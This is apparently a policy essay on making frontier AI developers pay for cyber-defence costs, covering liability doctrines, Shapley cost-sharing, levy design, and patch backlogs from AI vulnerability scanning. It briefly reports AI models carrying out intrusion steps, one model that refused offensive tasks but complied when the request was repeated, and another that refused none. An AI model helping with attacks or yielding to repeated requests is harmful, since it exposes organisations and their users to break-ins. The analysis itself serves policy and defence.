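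The Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a weak defence for the break-in, since a driver who causes a crash is not excused because other people also speed, but it is a better defence against paying for everybody's security. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Hugging Face can add up what it spent on responding to this attack. But a bank that strengthened its network after reading about the attack can't attribute all of that spending to OpenAI, because it was also guarding against Anthropic's models, Google's models and any model a criminal could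 download.

A levy on tokens sold or on revenue would have collected nothing for the prototype, because it was not on sale.

### Attacks with many possible sources

Most of the recent rise in attacks has no such trail. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers see both criminal gangs and the most persistent hacking groups increasingly using generative AI. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations and had AI carry out steps of an attack with human approval. Investigators learned how this group worked because it had left its own systems exposed, and more careful criminals would leave less evidence.

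Attackers have many models to choose from. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper models did not always perform as well. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but complied when the request was repeated. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

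Many people can contribute to a single cost, as happened with the PHP flaws that forced European government websites offline in October 2026. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that the code was about a decade old. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that several parties used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw. Another team heard that something was coming in PHP and found the same flaw that night. News of the fix then leaked more than six hours early. PHP's programmers, OpenAI, the researchers and whoever broke the embargo all contributed to the rush to patch, although the researchers were trying to help.

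It is also hard to know what would have happened without a given model. In early October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, argued that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, attacks would have accelerated but society would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 was by then about as capable and little had visibly changed. A burst of serious flaws and intrusions followed later that month, which some experts called "Black October". *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the unusually high number of incidents to AI that finds flaws and helps hackers exploit them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it, and points out that finding a flaw is only one step of an attack. The timing is equally consistent with open-weight models making things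 worse and with defenders using closed models to find old flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

### What a court would need to know

American law has several rules for harm with more than one possible cause.

| Rule | What each developer pays | What a court must know |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causation | The harm that would not have happened without it | Which model the attacker used, and what the attacker would have done otherwise |
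| Joint and several liability | Up to the whole loss | That each developer contributed to a harm nobody can divide |
| Apportionment | A share based on its contribution | A reasonable basis for dividing the harm |
| Market-share liability | A share based on its sales | Who sold what, and that the products were equally dangerous |

But-for causation fails as a test when an attacker could have quickly switched to another model, because each developer can truthfully say that the attack would have happened without it. Courts have faced the same problem when two fires merged and destroyed a property that either would have destroyed alone, and they have often held whoever started either fire liable. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a companion in the eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the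 shot was not his. That was fair because both had been careless and nobody else could have fired. The possible sources of an AI attack, by contrast, may include a developer that took every sensible precaution and a foreign one that never appears in court.

Joint and several liability, which Superfund often imposes and the ARCH Act would also impose, can make any one company pay the whole loss. In California's lead-paint case, an appeals court in 2017 upheld an order making three companies pay jointly into a fund to remove lead hazards from homes in ten cities and counties. The governments did not have to prove whose paint was on which wall, because the companies had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. The suit against OpenAI also alleges a public nuisance, but the remedies Xinhua lists do not include a fund for other people's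 defences. Some other state courts have refused to apply nuisance law this broadly. Rhode Island's Supreme Court rejected a lead-paint claim in 2008 because the makers no longer controlled the paint, and publishers of open-weight models could make the same argument.

Under Superfund, a company can sometimes avoid paying the whole bill by showing how to divide it. The leading case is *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), about a chemical distributor in Arvin, California, that had rented part of its site from two railway companies. The trial judge multiplied three fractions:

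- the railways' land was 19% of the site
- the distributor had used it for 45% of the time it operated there
- the chemicals spilled on it accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination

The product is about 6%. The judge raised this by half to allow for error and charged the railways 9%. The Supreme Court approved this rough calculation, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to divide the cost of AI harms. Suppose attacks cost hospitals $100 million in a year, a developer's model was available for half of that year, and investigators traced 30% of the attacks in that half to it. If the attacks were spread evenly, the developer's share would be $15 million, or $22.5 million with the same allowance for error. The railways' share was easier to calculate than a developer's would be, because their land had a boundary and the lease had dates. A closed developer can search its own records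 for misuse, but the publisher of a downloadable model has no record of what people do with it on their own computers.

The same decision helps developers in another way. Shell had sold chemicals to the distributor knowing that some would spill on delivery. The Court held that this knowledge alone did not make Shell liable, because Shell had not intended anyone to dump the chemicals. A developer that knows a few customers will misuse its model is in a similar position. A law meant to charge that developer would have to make it liable explicitly, because Superfund's wording would not be enough.

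Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff had developed tumours after her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later she could not tell which had supplied her mother. California's Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. In 1988 the court added that no company had to cover the share of an absent one, so if the companies in court had sold 80% of the drug, the victim could recover only 80% of the loss.

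The DES makers sold essentially the same pill, but AI models differ in how well they break into networks and how readily they help users do it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in one evaluation. Dividing the bill by sales would therefore have the same fault as a levy on revenue, since a careless developer with few customers would pay almost nothing. Dividing it by recorded misuse would be fairer, but would penalise the developers that look hardest for misuse.

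### Dividing a $1.2 billion bill

An example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Developer A reaches a dangerous capability at the start of a year, B reaches it after three months and C after seven. Society spends $100 million a month on defence whether one, two or all three developers have the capability, so the year's bill is $1.2 billion.

Without A, the spending would have started three months later, so A owes $300 million under but-for causation. If only B or only C had been absent, nothing would have changed, so they owe nothing. That leaves $900 million unpaid, even though there would have been no cost if none of the three had built such a model.

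The alternative is to divide each month's cost equally among the developers that have the capability in that month.

| Months | Cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | $300 million | $300 million | None | None |
| Next four | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million | None |
| Last five | $500 million | $167 million | $167 million | $167 million |
| **Year** | **$1.2 billion** | **$667 million** | **$367 million** | **$167 million** |

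These amounts are also the Shapley value, a method of sharing costs that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It starts by asking what any group of developers would have cost society on its own. If the group's first member reaches the capability after *m* months, the answer in millions of dollars is:

*cost* = 100 × (12 − *m*)

The method then adds the developers to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and charges each the average amount by which it raises the cost. A adds $1.2 billion in the two of the six orders where it comes first. It adds $700 million in the one where it comes straight after C, because C alone would have cost $500 million. It adds $300 million in the three where it comes after B. A's average is therefore $667 million. Economists have used the same arithmetic to divide the cost of an airport runway between small planes and the large ones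 that need a longer one.

The two rules reward different behaviour, as a one-month delay shows.

| Who waits a month | Fall in society's cost | Fall in its bill under but-for causation | Fall in its bill under equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| B | None | None | $50 million |
| C | None | None | $33 million |
| All three | $100 million | None | $33 million each |

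But-for causation gives A the right incentive to delay, but it gives the three developers no incentive to agree to delay together, because A would still be three months ahead of B and would still owe $300 million. Under equal division, the developers keep the whole saving from such an agreement. The drawback is that B and C can also reduce what they owe by delaying on their own, which saves society nothing and leaves A to pay the difference. Equal division covers the full cost of the defences, so it is better suited to cost recovery.

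Both rules depend on knowing when each developer reached the capability. AISI's four-to-seven-month range came from two kinds of tests on similar open-weight models. If C had reached the capability after four months instead of seven, it would owe $267 million under equal division, which is $100 million more. Developers would therefore spend heavily on lawyers and experts to get a date changed by three months.

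The example also assumes that a second or third developer adds nothing to the danger. If C publishes its weights and the monthly cost rises to $160 million for the last five months, C alone has caused the extra $300 million. The Shapley method would then charge C about $467 million and leave the other two bills unchanged. Under this rule, how a developer releases a model can affect its bill more than whether it was first.

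### Paying for imitation

Under both rules, A can cut its bill by helping B catch up sooner. If A shared its methods and B caught up after one month instead of three, A would owe $200 million less under but-for causation and $100 million less under equal division. This incentive is perverse if more developers mean more ways for a dangerous model to leak.

A government could correct this by charging A for the imitation it made possible. If B would have needed five months without A's help, the defence spending would have started five months later without A. Under but-for causation, A should then pay $500 million instead of $300 million. If neither rival could have reached the capability within the year, A should pay the full $1.2 billion. Under equal division, the government could charge A instead of B for B's $100 million share of the cost of the two months B gained.

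Nobody can observe how long B would have taken alone. When two companies make a similar jump in the same month, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in April, copying is an unlikely explanation, because a frontier model takes longer than that to build. A gap of several months gives a rival time to study published methods or train its own model on the first one's answers (distillation), but also time to come up with the same idea independently.

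It would be reasonable to charge the first developer for copying it could have prevented at modest cost, such as the theft of poorly protected weights or bulk collection of its model's answers. But it would be a mistake to charge it merely for showing that a capability is possible. The imitator chose to follow, and a developer that owed money whenever a rival learned from its papers would stop publishing all its research, including safety research.

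### Developers beyond reach

The three-way division works only if the government can make all three companies pay. Suppose C is a foreign competitor that publishes its weights and has no assets in the country. The government can either leave taxpayers to cover C's $167 million or split it between A and B. Splitting it would add $83 million to each company's bill, raising A's to $750 million and B's to $450 million.

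This is close to the situation today. The leading open-weight models in both Raschka's general ranking and Epoch AI's cyber ranking are Chinese. Congress could charge Amazon for Ergo, but an attacker looking for a free model could already download a stronger one from China. CAISI judged the earlier GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models on cyber ability, so Congress could still charge the developers of most of the most dangerous models. But those models stay the most dangerous for only a few months, and the cost of defending against their capabilities continues after that.

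Congress could charge American cloud companies for hosting foreign models. The charge would reach businesses that rent those models, but not anyone who runs a model on private machines. AISI stresses that once a developer has published weights, other people can keep copying and sharing them indefinitely, so even a publisher that agreed to pay could not reduce the danger by withdrawing the model.

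### Charging without proof

Supporters of a levy can reasonably reply that a legislature can tax frontier developers without proving who caused which harm, because as a group they make defence more expensive. Superfund's taxes on oil and chemicals work the same way.

A 1991 California law charged companies in industries responsible for lead contamination to pay for testing and treating children. Officials set each company's fee according to its past and present responsibility, and exempted any company that showed its product had left no lasting contamination. Sinclair Paint sued, and in 1997 the state's Supreme Court accepted that such a charge could be a regulatory fee if it bore a reasonable relation to the harm. The legislature could pass regulatory fees by simple majority. In 2010 voters passed Proposition 26, which turned many fees of this kind into taxes that need a two-thirds vote,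 and an AI levy in California would probably need one too.

The reply deals with proof in court, but someone still has to set each developer's share. A levy on revenue divides the cost among developers by sales, much as *Sindell* divided damages by market share. The advantage of a levy is that a legislature can settle the formula once, in advance, whereas the parties to a lawsuit would argue about it after every attack.

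### Charging for past releases

A levy is legally safest when it covers only what developers do after it becomes law. Congress may also cover past conduct, within limits. The constitutional ban on retroactive laws applies to punishment, not to ordinary taxes or civil liability, but courts assume that a law applies only to future conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise, as the Supreme Court explained in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994).

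Whether a retroactive tax is upheld depends partly on how far back it reaches. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a change to the estate tax that reached back slightly more than a year, partly because Congress had acted promptly and the period was modest. On that reasoning, a tax enacted in 2027 on developers' 2026 revenue might survive, but a tax on revenue since 2023 would be riskier.

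Two cases about coal miners show the limits on other charges. In 1976 the Court let Congress make mining companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law passed, because it was rational to spread the cost among those who had profited from the work. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) the Court struck down a charge for retired miners' health care as applied to a company that had left the coal business in the 1960s. Four justices considered the burden, estimated at $50 million to $100 million, severe, out of proportion to the company's experience and unforeseeable. A fifth agreed with the result for a different reason, so the decision gives no clear test. Lower courts have still upheld Superfund's retroactive liability since then.

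Frontier developers look more like the first group of mining companies. They are still in business, their releases are recent, and several of them warned publicly about misuse before it happened, so they would struggle to argue that the cost was unforeseeable. They could still challenge a very large bill for a single old release.

Congress could avoid the argument by counting only the months after the law takes effect, but this would change who pays. If a law that divides each month's spending equally took effect halfway through the year in the example, it would cover $600 million of spending. A and B would owe $217 million each and C would owe $167 million, with A owing nothing for the three months it was alone at the frontier.

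A law that charges only for future activity would be weakest against open-weight models. A company selling access to an old closed model still earns revenue that a government can tax, but one that released its weights before the law took effect and earns nothing from them has no later sales to tax, however long attackers keep using the copies. To make that company pay, Congress would have to charge for the original release, and courts would examine that kind of retroactive charge most closely.

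## Whether the money would reach defenders

A charge on developers protects people only if someone spends the proceeds well. A legislature may use the money for something else or leave it unspent. Even if the money reaches people like the maintainers of the open-source tool curl, they may not have enough skilled colleagues to do the repairs it is meant to fund.

### Tobacco money that went elsewhere

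In 1998 the largest US cigarette companies settled state lawsuits over the cost of smoking by agreeing to pay the states every year. The states promised to spend a significant part of the money on preventing smoking and helping people quit, but the settlement did not require this, and each legislature decides how to use its state's share.

For fiscal 2026 the states expected $7 billion from the settlement and $14.7 billion from tobacco taxes, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. They budgeted $728.6 million, or 3.4% of the total, for prevention and quitting programmes. That is about a tenth of the year's settlement payments, even if none of it came from taxes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends spending $3.3 billion, less than half of the settlement money. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids'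 *Broken Promises to Our Children* finds that only Maine meets its recommended level and that 17 states spend less than a tenth of theirs.

Some of the tobacco settlement money goes to causes that are easy to defend, such as a programme of home visits by nurses that receives 28.7% of Colorado's payments, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Kentucky received $94.4 million and directs none of it specifically to tobacco prevention, according to lexingtonky.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*. Annual figures in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* show a 39% fall in state prevention spending between fiscal 2002 and fiscal 2012, although the companies kept paying.

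Suppose an AI levy raised $119 million a year, the central estimate for software repairs and outbreak warning. If legislatures treated it as they have treated the settlement, defenders would get at most about $12 million a year.

### Nuclear money that nobody spent

The Nuclear Waste Fund has the opposite problem. A 1982 law lets the government spend the fund only on nuclear waste, and for decades it has spent very little. Utilities paid a fee on nuclear electricity, and in return the federal government promised to start taking their used fuel by 31 January 1998, but it still hasn't. About 99,000 metric tons had built up by May 2026, nearly all of it at the plants that produced it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

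Between 1983 and September 2025, the Nuclear Waste Fund took in $62.9 billion, including interest, and the waste programme spent $11.5 billion. That left $51.4 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. In the last year of that period, the programme spent $22 million, some of it from outside the fund, while interest and investment gains added $1.9 billion to the fund.

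The reasons are partly political. In 1987 Congress named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a permanent nuclear waste site. Nevada objected, the Obama administration halted the project, and Congress has given it no new money since fiscal 2010.

The law made this stalemate easier to maintain. Bearden (2015) told Congress in *Nuclear Waste Fund* that the Department of Energy can't spend money from the fund until Congress appropriates it, and that those appropriations count against annual spending limits. The fees reduced the deficit in the years when utilities paid them, but spending them later counts as new spending with no new income to offset it, so nuclear waste has to compete with other programs for money. Cawley (2015) warned at the same hearing that paying for disposal every year would intensify that competition.

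Utilities have sued the government for the cost of storing the fuel themselves, and had collected $5.3 billion by September 2015. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* gives a later estimate of what the government owes. The damages come from the Treasury's Judgment Fund, which Congress has permanently authorised to pay court awards. The government therefore needs no vote in Congress to compensate utilities for its failure to move the waste, although it does need one to move it.

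Automatic funding alone would not have built a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, which also needed a licence and land and water rights. An AI fund would face fewer such obstacles, because repairing software such as curl doesn't require a licence.

### Oil money that pays out

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has paid for clean-ups for more than three decades. It began collecting a tax on each barrel of oil in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled about 11 million gallons in Alaska. When oil reaches the water, the Coast Guard can start work without waiting for Congress. According to FEMA's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*, the president can release up to $50 million a year for emergencies and add another $100 million if necessary. The government then bills whoever caused the spill and puts the money it recovers back into the fund.

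The arrangement is still in use. OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery* records an advance from the fund's emergency money to continue the clean-up after the August 2025 explosion at Smitty's Supply, a lubricants company in Louisiana.

The oil tax has lapsed several times, most recently on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS. The fund can keep paying because it has a large reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024 and earned $362 million in interest that year, more than Congress has recently withdrawn annually. The Superfund programme was spending far more each year when its taxes lapsed, and it used up its reserve.

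A reserve of $9.6 billion also suggests that the tax raised much more than the fund needed for ordinary spills. But the fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on a single incident, which is too little for the worst spills. BP and other companies directly paid about $67 billion for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which a poorer company could not have done.

| Source of money | Who holds it | What it can pay for | What has to happen first |
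|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco settlement | State governments | Whatever the legislature chooses | The legislature passes a budget |
| Nuclear Waste Fund | US Treasury | Nuclear waste disposal | Congress appropriates money within its spending limits |
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | US Treasury, with the Coast Guard running the fund | Spill clean-up, damage claims and related work | Nothing for up to $150 million a year; an appropriation for the rest |

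A separate account with a legally defined purpose kept the nuclear fees from going to schools or roads, but it didn't get them spent. The oil fund also has automatic release and an agency ready to use the money. A law creating an AI levy could copy both features, for example by releasing $120 million a year to named kinds of defence and leaving Congress to vote on anything more. Legislators would lose an annual chance to stop wasteful spending, so the automatic part should have a limit, as it does for oil. They could also repeal the arrangement at any time. If developers paid an independent non-profit instead, the money would never enter the Treasury, but voters would have no say in how the non-profit spent it.

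### What happened to the flaws Glasswing found

Defenders also need people who can use the money. The best evidence on this comes from Project Glasswing, where AI made finding flaws much easier, but people still had to do most of the remaining work.

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 free-software projects, according to Anthropic. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 that the model rated serious and found that 90.6% were real, though they rated some less severe than the model had. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Another 827 confirmed serious flaws had yet to be reported.

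Anthropic has continued to publish counts for flaws of every severity. The latest are from 2 November.

| Flaws of every severity | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Each day over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three patches. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

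Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were recent, and its policy allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw's details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing the fixes, so Anthropic has to search for them and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The 90-day window explains much less of the gap now. By late August, it had closed for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic reported before 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about three-fifths of them would still have no known patch in November. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its counts, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Unannounced repairs may account for some of the gap, but overload looks like the main cause.

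Companies that repair their own programs have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is largely because a business can tell its own engineers to fix its code, while free software usually depends on volunteers.

### Where another dollar would help most

In their May 2026 paper, Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking reports, reviewing repairs and releasing them. They break the cost into stages:

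*cost per accepted fix* = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) ÷ *N*

*G* is the cost of generating reports, *V* is the cost of checking them, and *R* is the cost of preparing tests and patches. *T* is the cost of the maintainers' own review and release work, and *N* is the number of flaws that turn out to be real.

Suppose a $5,000 scan produces 100 reports, of which 20 are real. That is close to the result of an earlier AI scan, in which Mozilla accepted 22 of 112 reports about its Firefox browser as vulnerabilities. If labor costs $150 an hour, spending an hour on each report to check it costs $15,000 in total. Preparing repairs takes ten hours per real flaw and costs $30,000, and maintainers spend another 20 hours on each flaw, which costs $60,000. Including the scan, the total is $110,000, or $5,500 per fix.

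If scanning became free, the cost per fix would fall only to $5,250. If well-tested patches halved the maintainers' work, it would fall to $4,000. With a more accurate model, such as Mythos Preview, checking takes up less of the cost and repair takes up more.

Pesoli and colleagues therefore want whoever runs the scan to pay for checking reports and drafting patches before contacting a maintainer. Anthropic pays outside firms to check many of its findings. But by November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received (63%) had come directly from Anthropic without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request.

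A patch protects users only after they install it. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security company VulnCheck on 884 vulnerabilities that were first known to be exploited in 2025. Attackers exploited about 29% of them on or before the day they were published. The rest were already public when they were first known to be exploited, so quick updates might have prevented many of those attacks. Only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 were confirmed as exploited by the end of the year. A fund could therefore do more good by helping hospitals install a few urgent updates than by paying for every minor repair.

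Some defences don't depend on patches. Stronger logins, for example, would help against attackers who use stolen passwords or similar credentials. In Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, attackers got in that way in 22% of cases and by exploiting a flaw in 20%.

Finding flaws still matters for software that nobody has scanned, since an attacker may find them first. The results can also show which broader defences work. When Mozilla's engineers read the records of an AI's attempts to break into Firefox, they saw it repeatedly try a route they had already closed by changing the browser's design. One such change can block many attacks and spare maintainers many separate repairs.

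### Money or skilled people

The backlog would be cheap to clear if the right people were available. At 40 hours per repair, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch would take about 178,000 hours, or a year's work for 111 people. At $150 an hour, this would cost $27 million, less than 3% of the value of what OpenAI has promised defenders, which is mostly or entirely access to its models. The 40 hours is a guess, and some of the reports will turn out to be wrong, but the industry could afford even twice the cost.

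However, the work is spread over 680 projects, averaging about 260 hours each. A newcomer can't simply move from one to the next, because a repair can break other programs and reviewers have to know the code. If a volunteer already knows a project and would work on it two days a week for pay, money is the limit, and a grant could increase capacity within weeks. If the maintainers can't work more hours, or a project has no active maintainer, the limit is skilled labour.

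Training takes longer and can slow repairs at first. Suppose ten maintainers each fix three flaws a month, and a fund hires ten trainees. For six months, each trainee takes up a quarter of one maintainer's time and fixes one flaw every two months. Repairs fall from 30 a month to 27.5. If the trainees then become as productive as their teachers, repairs rise to 60 a month. A six-month grant would end just as repairs were about to increase, while a three-year grant would result in about 1,965 repairs, compared with 1,080 without the trainees.

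Maintainers are already patching faster. They released about three patches a week for Anthropic's findings between the start of November 2025 and 22 May 2026, and about 23 a week from then until November. This exaggerates the growth in capacity, because many of the early reports arrived near the end of the first period, but it does show that capacity can grow. A fund could reasonably start by paying existing maintainers to work more hours and hiring outside engineers to prepare patches, while also training new maintainers.

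### What credits and cash can buy

| Work | What credits can buy | What cash can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Scans with the donor's models | Scans with any model, or a human audit |
| Checking reports | A model's assessment | An expert's time |
| Repairing software | Draft patches and tests | A maintainer to review and release them |
| Installing repairs | Help finding old copies and planning updates | Technicians and replacement equipment |

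Credits for scanning create a need for cash, because the flaws that scans find cost money to repair. At $10,000 to $20,000 per project, $1 million of credits would scan 50 to 100 projects. Glasswing's results suggest that each project would have about four serious flaws. At $6,000 per repair, fixing them all would cost about $1.2 million to $2.3 million. If AI-written patches halved the human work, the repairs would still cost $600,000 to $1.2 million.

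For free software, then, donors should probably give roughly equal amounts of cash and credits, rather than the 1-to-70 ratio of the developers' 2026 programmes. That imbalance matters less for recipients such as banks, whose own staff can work on what a model finds. But a small water company with no security staff is more like a volunteer project.

### What a fund should publish

Anyone paying into a fund, and anyone relying on it, should be able to see where the money goes and what it achieves. The most useful figures would be:

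- money collected, released, paid to defenders and left in the account
- time from application to payment
- reports sent to maintainers, and the share they accepted
- hours that maintainers spent on reports, including false ones
- serious flaws still without a patch, and how long each has waited
- share of affected systems running the repaired version after 30 and 90 days

If the tobacco or nuclear case were repeated, the spending figures would show it within a year or two. Pesoli and colleagues recommend several of the other figures for anyone who runs a large AI scan. Anthropic already publishes reports and patches, but not maintainers' hours or how many users have installed a fix. A fund could estimate the share of users who have installed one by checking a sample of the systems it helps protect.

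Outsiders also need a way to check the figures. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic began publishing its results, VulnCheck found details of only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had reported 88 security advisories. Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to update, which is sensible but makes its totals hard to verify. A fund could let an independent auditor examine a random sample in confidence.

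If a fund publishes only one measure of its software work, a good choice is the one Pesoli and colleagues use, accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Suppose one programme sends maintainers 1,000 reports, which take them 2,000 hours and lead to 50 fixes. Another sends 200 reports with tested patches, which take 1,200 hours and lead to 120 fixes. Although the first programme found more suspected flaws, the second produced four times as many fixes per hour.

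## Whether paying encourages developers to take more risk

Even well-spent money could leave society worse off if paying it made developers less careful. This could happen in four ways. Insurance or a pool might cover a developer's losses, so an accident would cost it less. The law might protect a developer from lawsuits in return for a payment or a certificate. Executives might feel that a contribution had earned them some leeway. Or officials might go easier on companies that contribute.

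### When a levy changes the choice of care

A simple model shows when a levy affects safety. The developer chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to keep its total cost as low as possible:

*total cost* = *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*L*, *W*) + *T*

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of a disaster, which falls as the developer spends more on care. *L* is the damage and *W* is the developer's wealth. The developer loses the smaller of the two, because it can't pay out more than it has. *T* is the levy.

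Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could cause a $40 billion disaster. If it spends $100 million on precautions, the chance of disaster is 1%, and each doubling of that spending halves the chance.

| Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Care plus developer's loss | Care plus everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2% | $200 million | $250 million | $850 million |
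| $100 million | 1% | $100 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| $200 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $250 million | $400 million |
| $400 million | 0.25% | $25 million | $425 million | $500 million |

With no levy, the developer spends $100 million, which minimizes its own costs. Spending $200 million would be better for society, but the developer ignores the $30 billion of damage that it could never pay for.

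A levy of $1 billion that stays the same whatever the developer does adds $1 billion to the developer's total in every row, which by itself leaves $100 million as the cheapest choice. But the levy also leaves the developer with $9 billion to lose instead of $10 billion, so it cuts spending on care to about $95 million, and the chance of disaster rises to about 1.05%. A levy of $119 million, the central estimate for software repairs and outbreak warning, would reduce spending on care by only about $600,000. If the developer could still pay for all the damage after the levy, spending on care would not fall.

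A levy that falls as the developer takes more care works better. Suppose the government set the levy equal to the expected damage that the developer could not pay for. The levy would be $300 million if the developer spent $100 million on care and $150 million if it spent $200 million. Spending the extra $100 million would save the developer $150 million in levy and $50 million in expected losses. It would therefore choose the amount of care that is best for society, apart from a small difference because the levy reduces its wealth. The government would have to observe how careful the developer was, which is as hard here as for any risk rating.

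A charge influences only the behaviour that changes the bill. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Under that rule, a company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 80 saves nothing by cutting its use to 70, but it has a good reason not to reserve more than it needs.

### Insurance that removes the loss

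If an insurer or a public fund covers every accident for a fixed price, the developer in the example has no financial reason to spend anything on care. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can reverse the effect if it can see how careful the developer is. Suppose the law required cover for the full $40 billion and the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected damage. A developer that spent $100 million on care would pay a premium of $400 million, while one that spent $200 million would pay $200 million. The developer would choose the safer option because it would save $100 million overall.

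Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) reach a similar conclusion about underground fuel tanks in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* Small companies can escape fines by going bankrupt, so fines deter them less, but insurance can still lead them to take enough care.

American petrol stations provide unusually good evidence on how much the price structure affects risk-taking. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to show they could pay to clean up leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to cover the cost. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, however old or leaky it was, and a fuel tax supplied most of the money. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

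Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One company's 2004 rates ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost roughly $3,000 more to buy, but the lower premiums were worth more than $5,300 over 30 years.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After Michigan switched, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to its neighbours. The paper estimates that the change prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

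The states were not assigned at random, but two facts make the result persuasive. Almost every owner used the public fund where one existed, so careful owners had not chosen private insurance instead. Michigan had also expected a larger leak problem than other states when it closed its fund.

The public tank funds resemble an AI liability pool in which every member pays the same premium. The comparison doesn't extend to a levy that pays curl's maintainers, because that levy wouldn't change how much a developer itself loses in an accident. Tank insurers could also set prices by a tank's age, material and number of walls. An AI insurer has no equivalent checklist, although it would have so few customers that it could inspect each one closely.

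A pool can also limit carelessness by using Friedman's exhaustion threshold, which, unlike the Price-Anderson cap, keeps all of a developer's wealth at stake. Friedman adds that any remaining carelessness would give the other members more reason to press for safety.

### Regulators who relax

The tank funds were supposed to cover only owners who met federal technical standards. William Foskett, an official in the EPA's tank office, told Yin and colleagues in 2004 that states with the power to limit cover for owners who broke the rules didn't necessarily use it. Owners and state legislators had come to see payment as an entitlement, and withholding the money would have delayed the clean-up.

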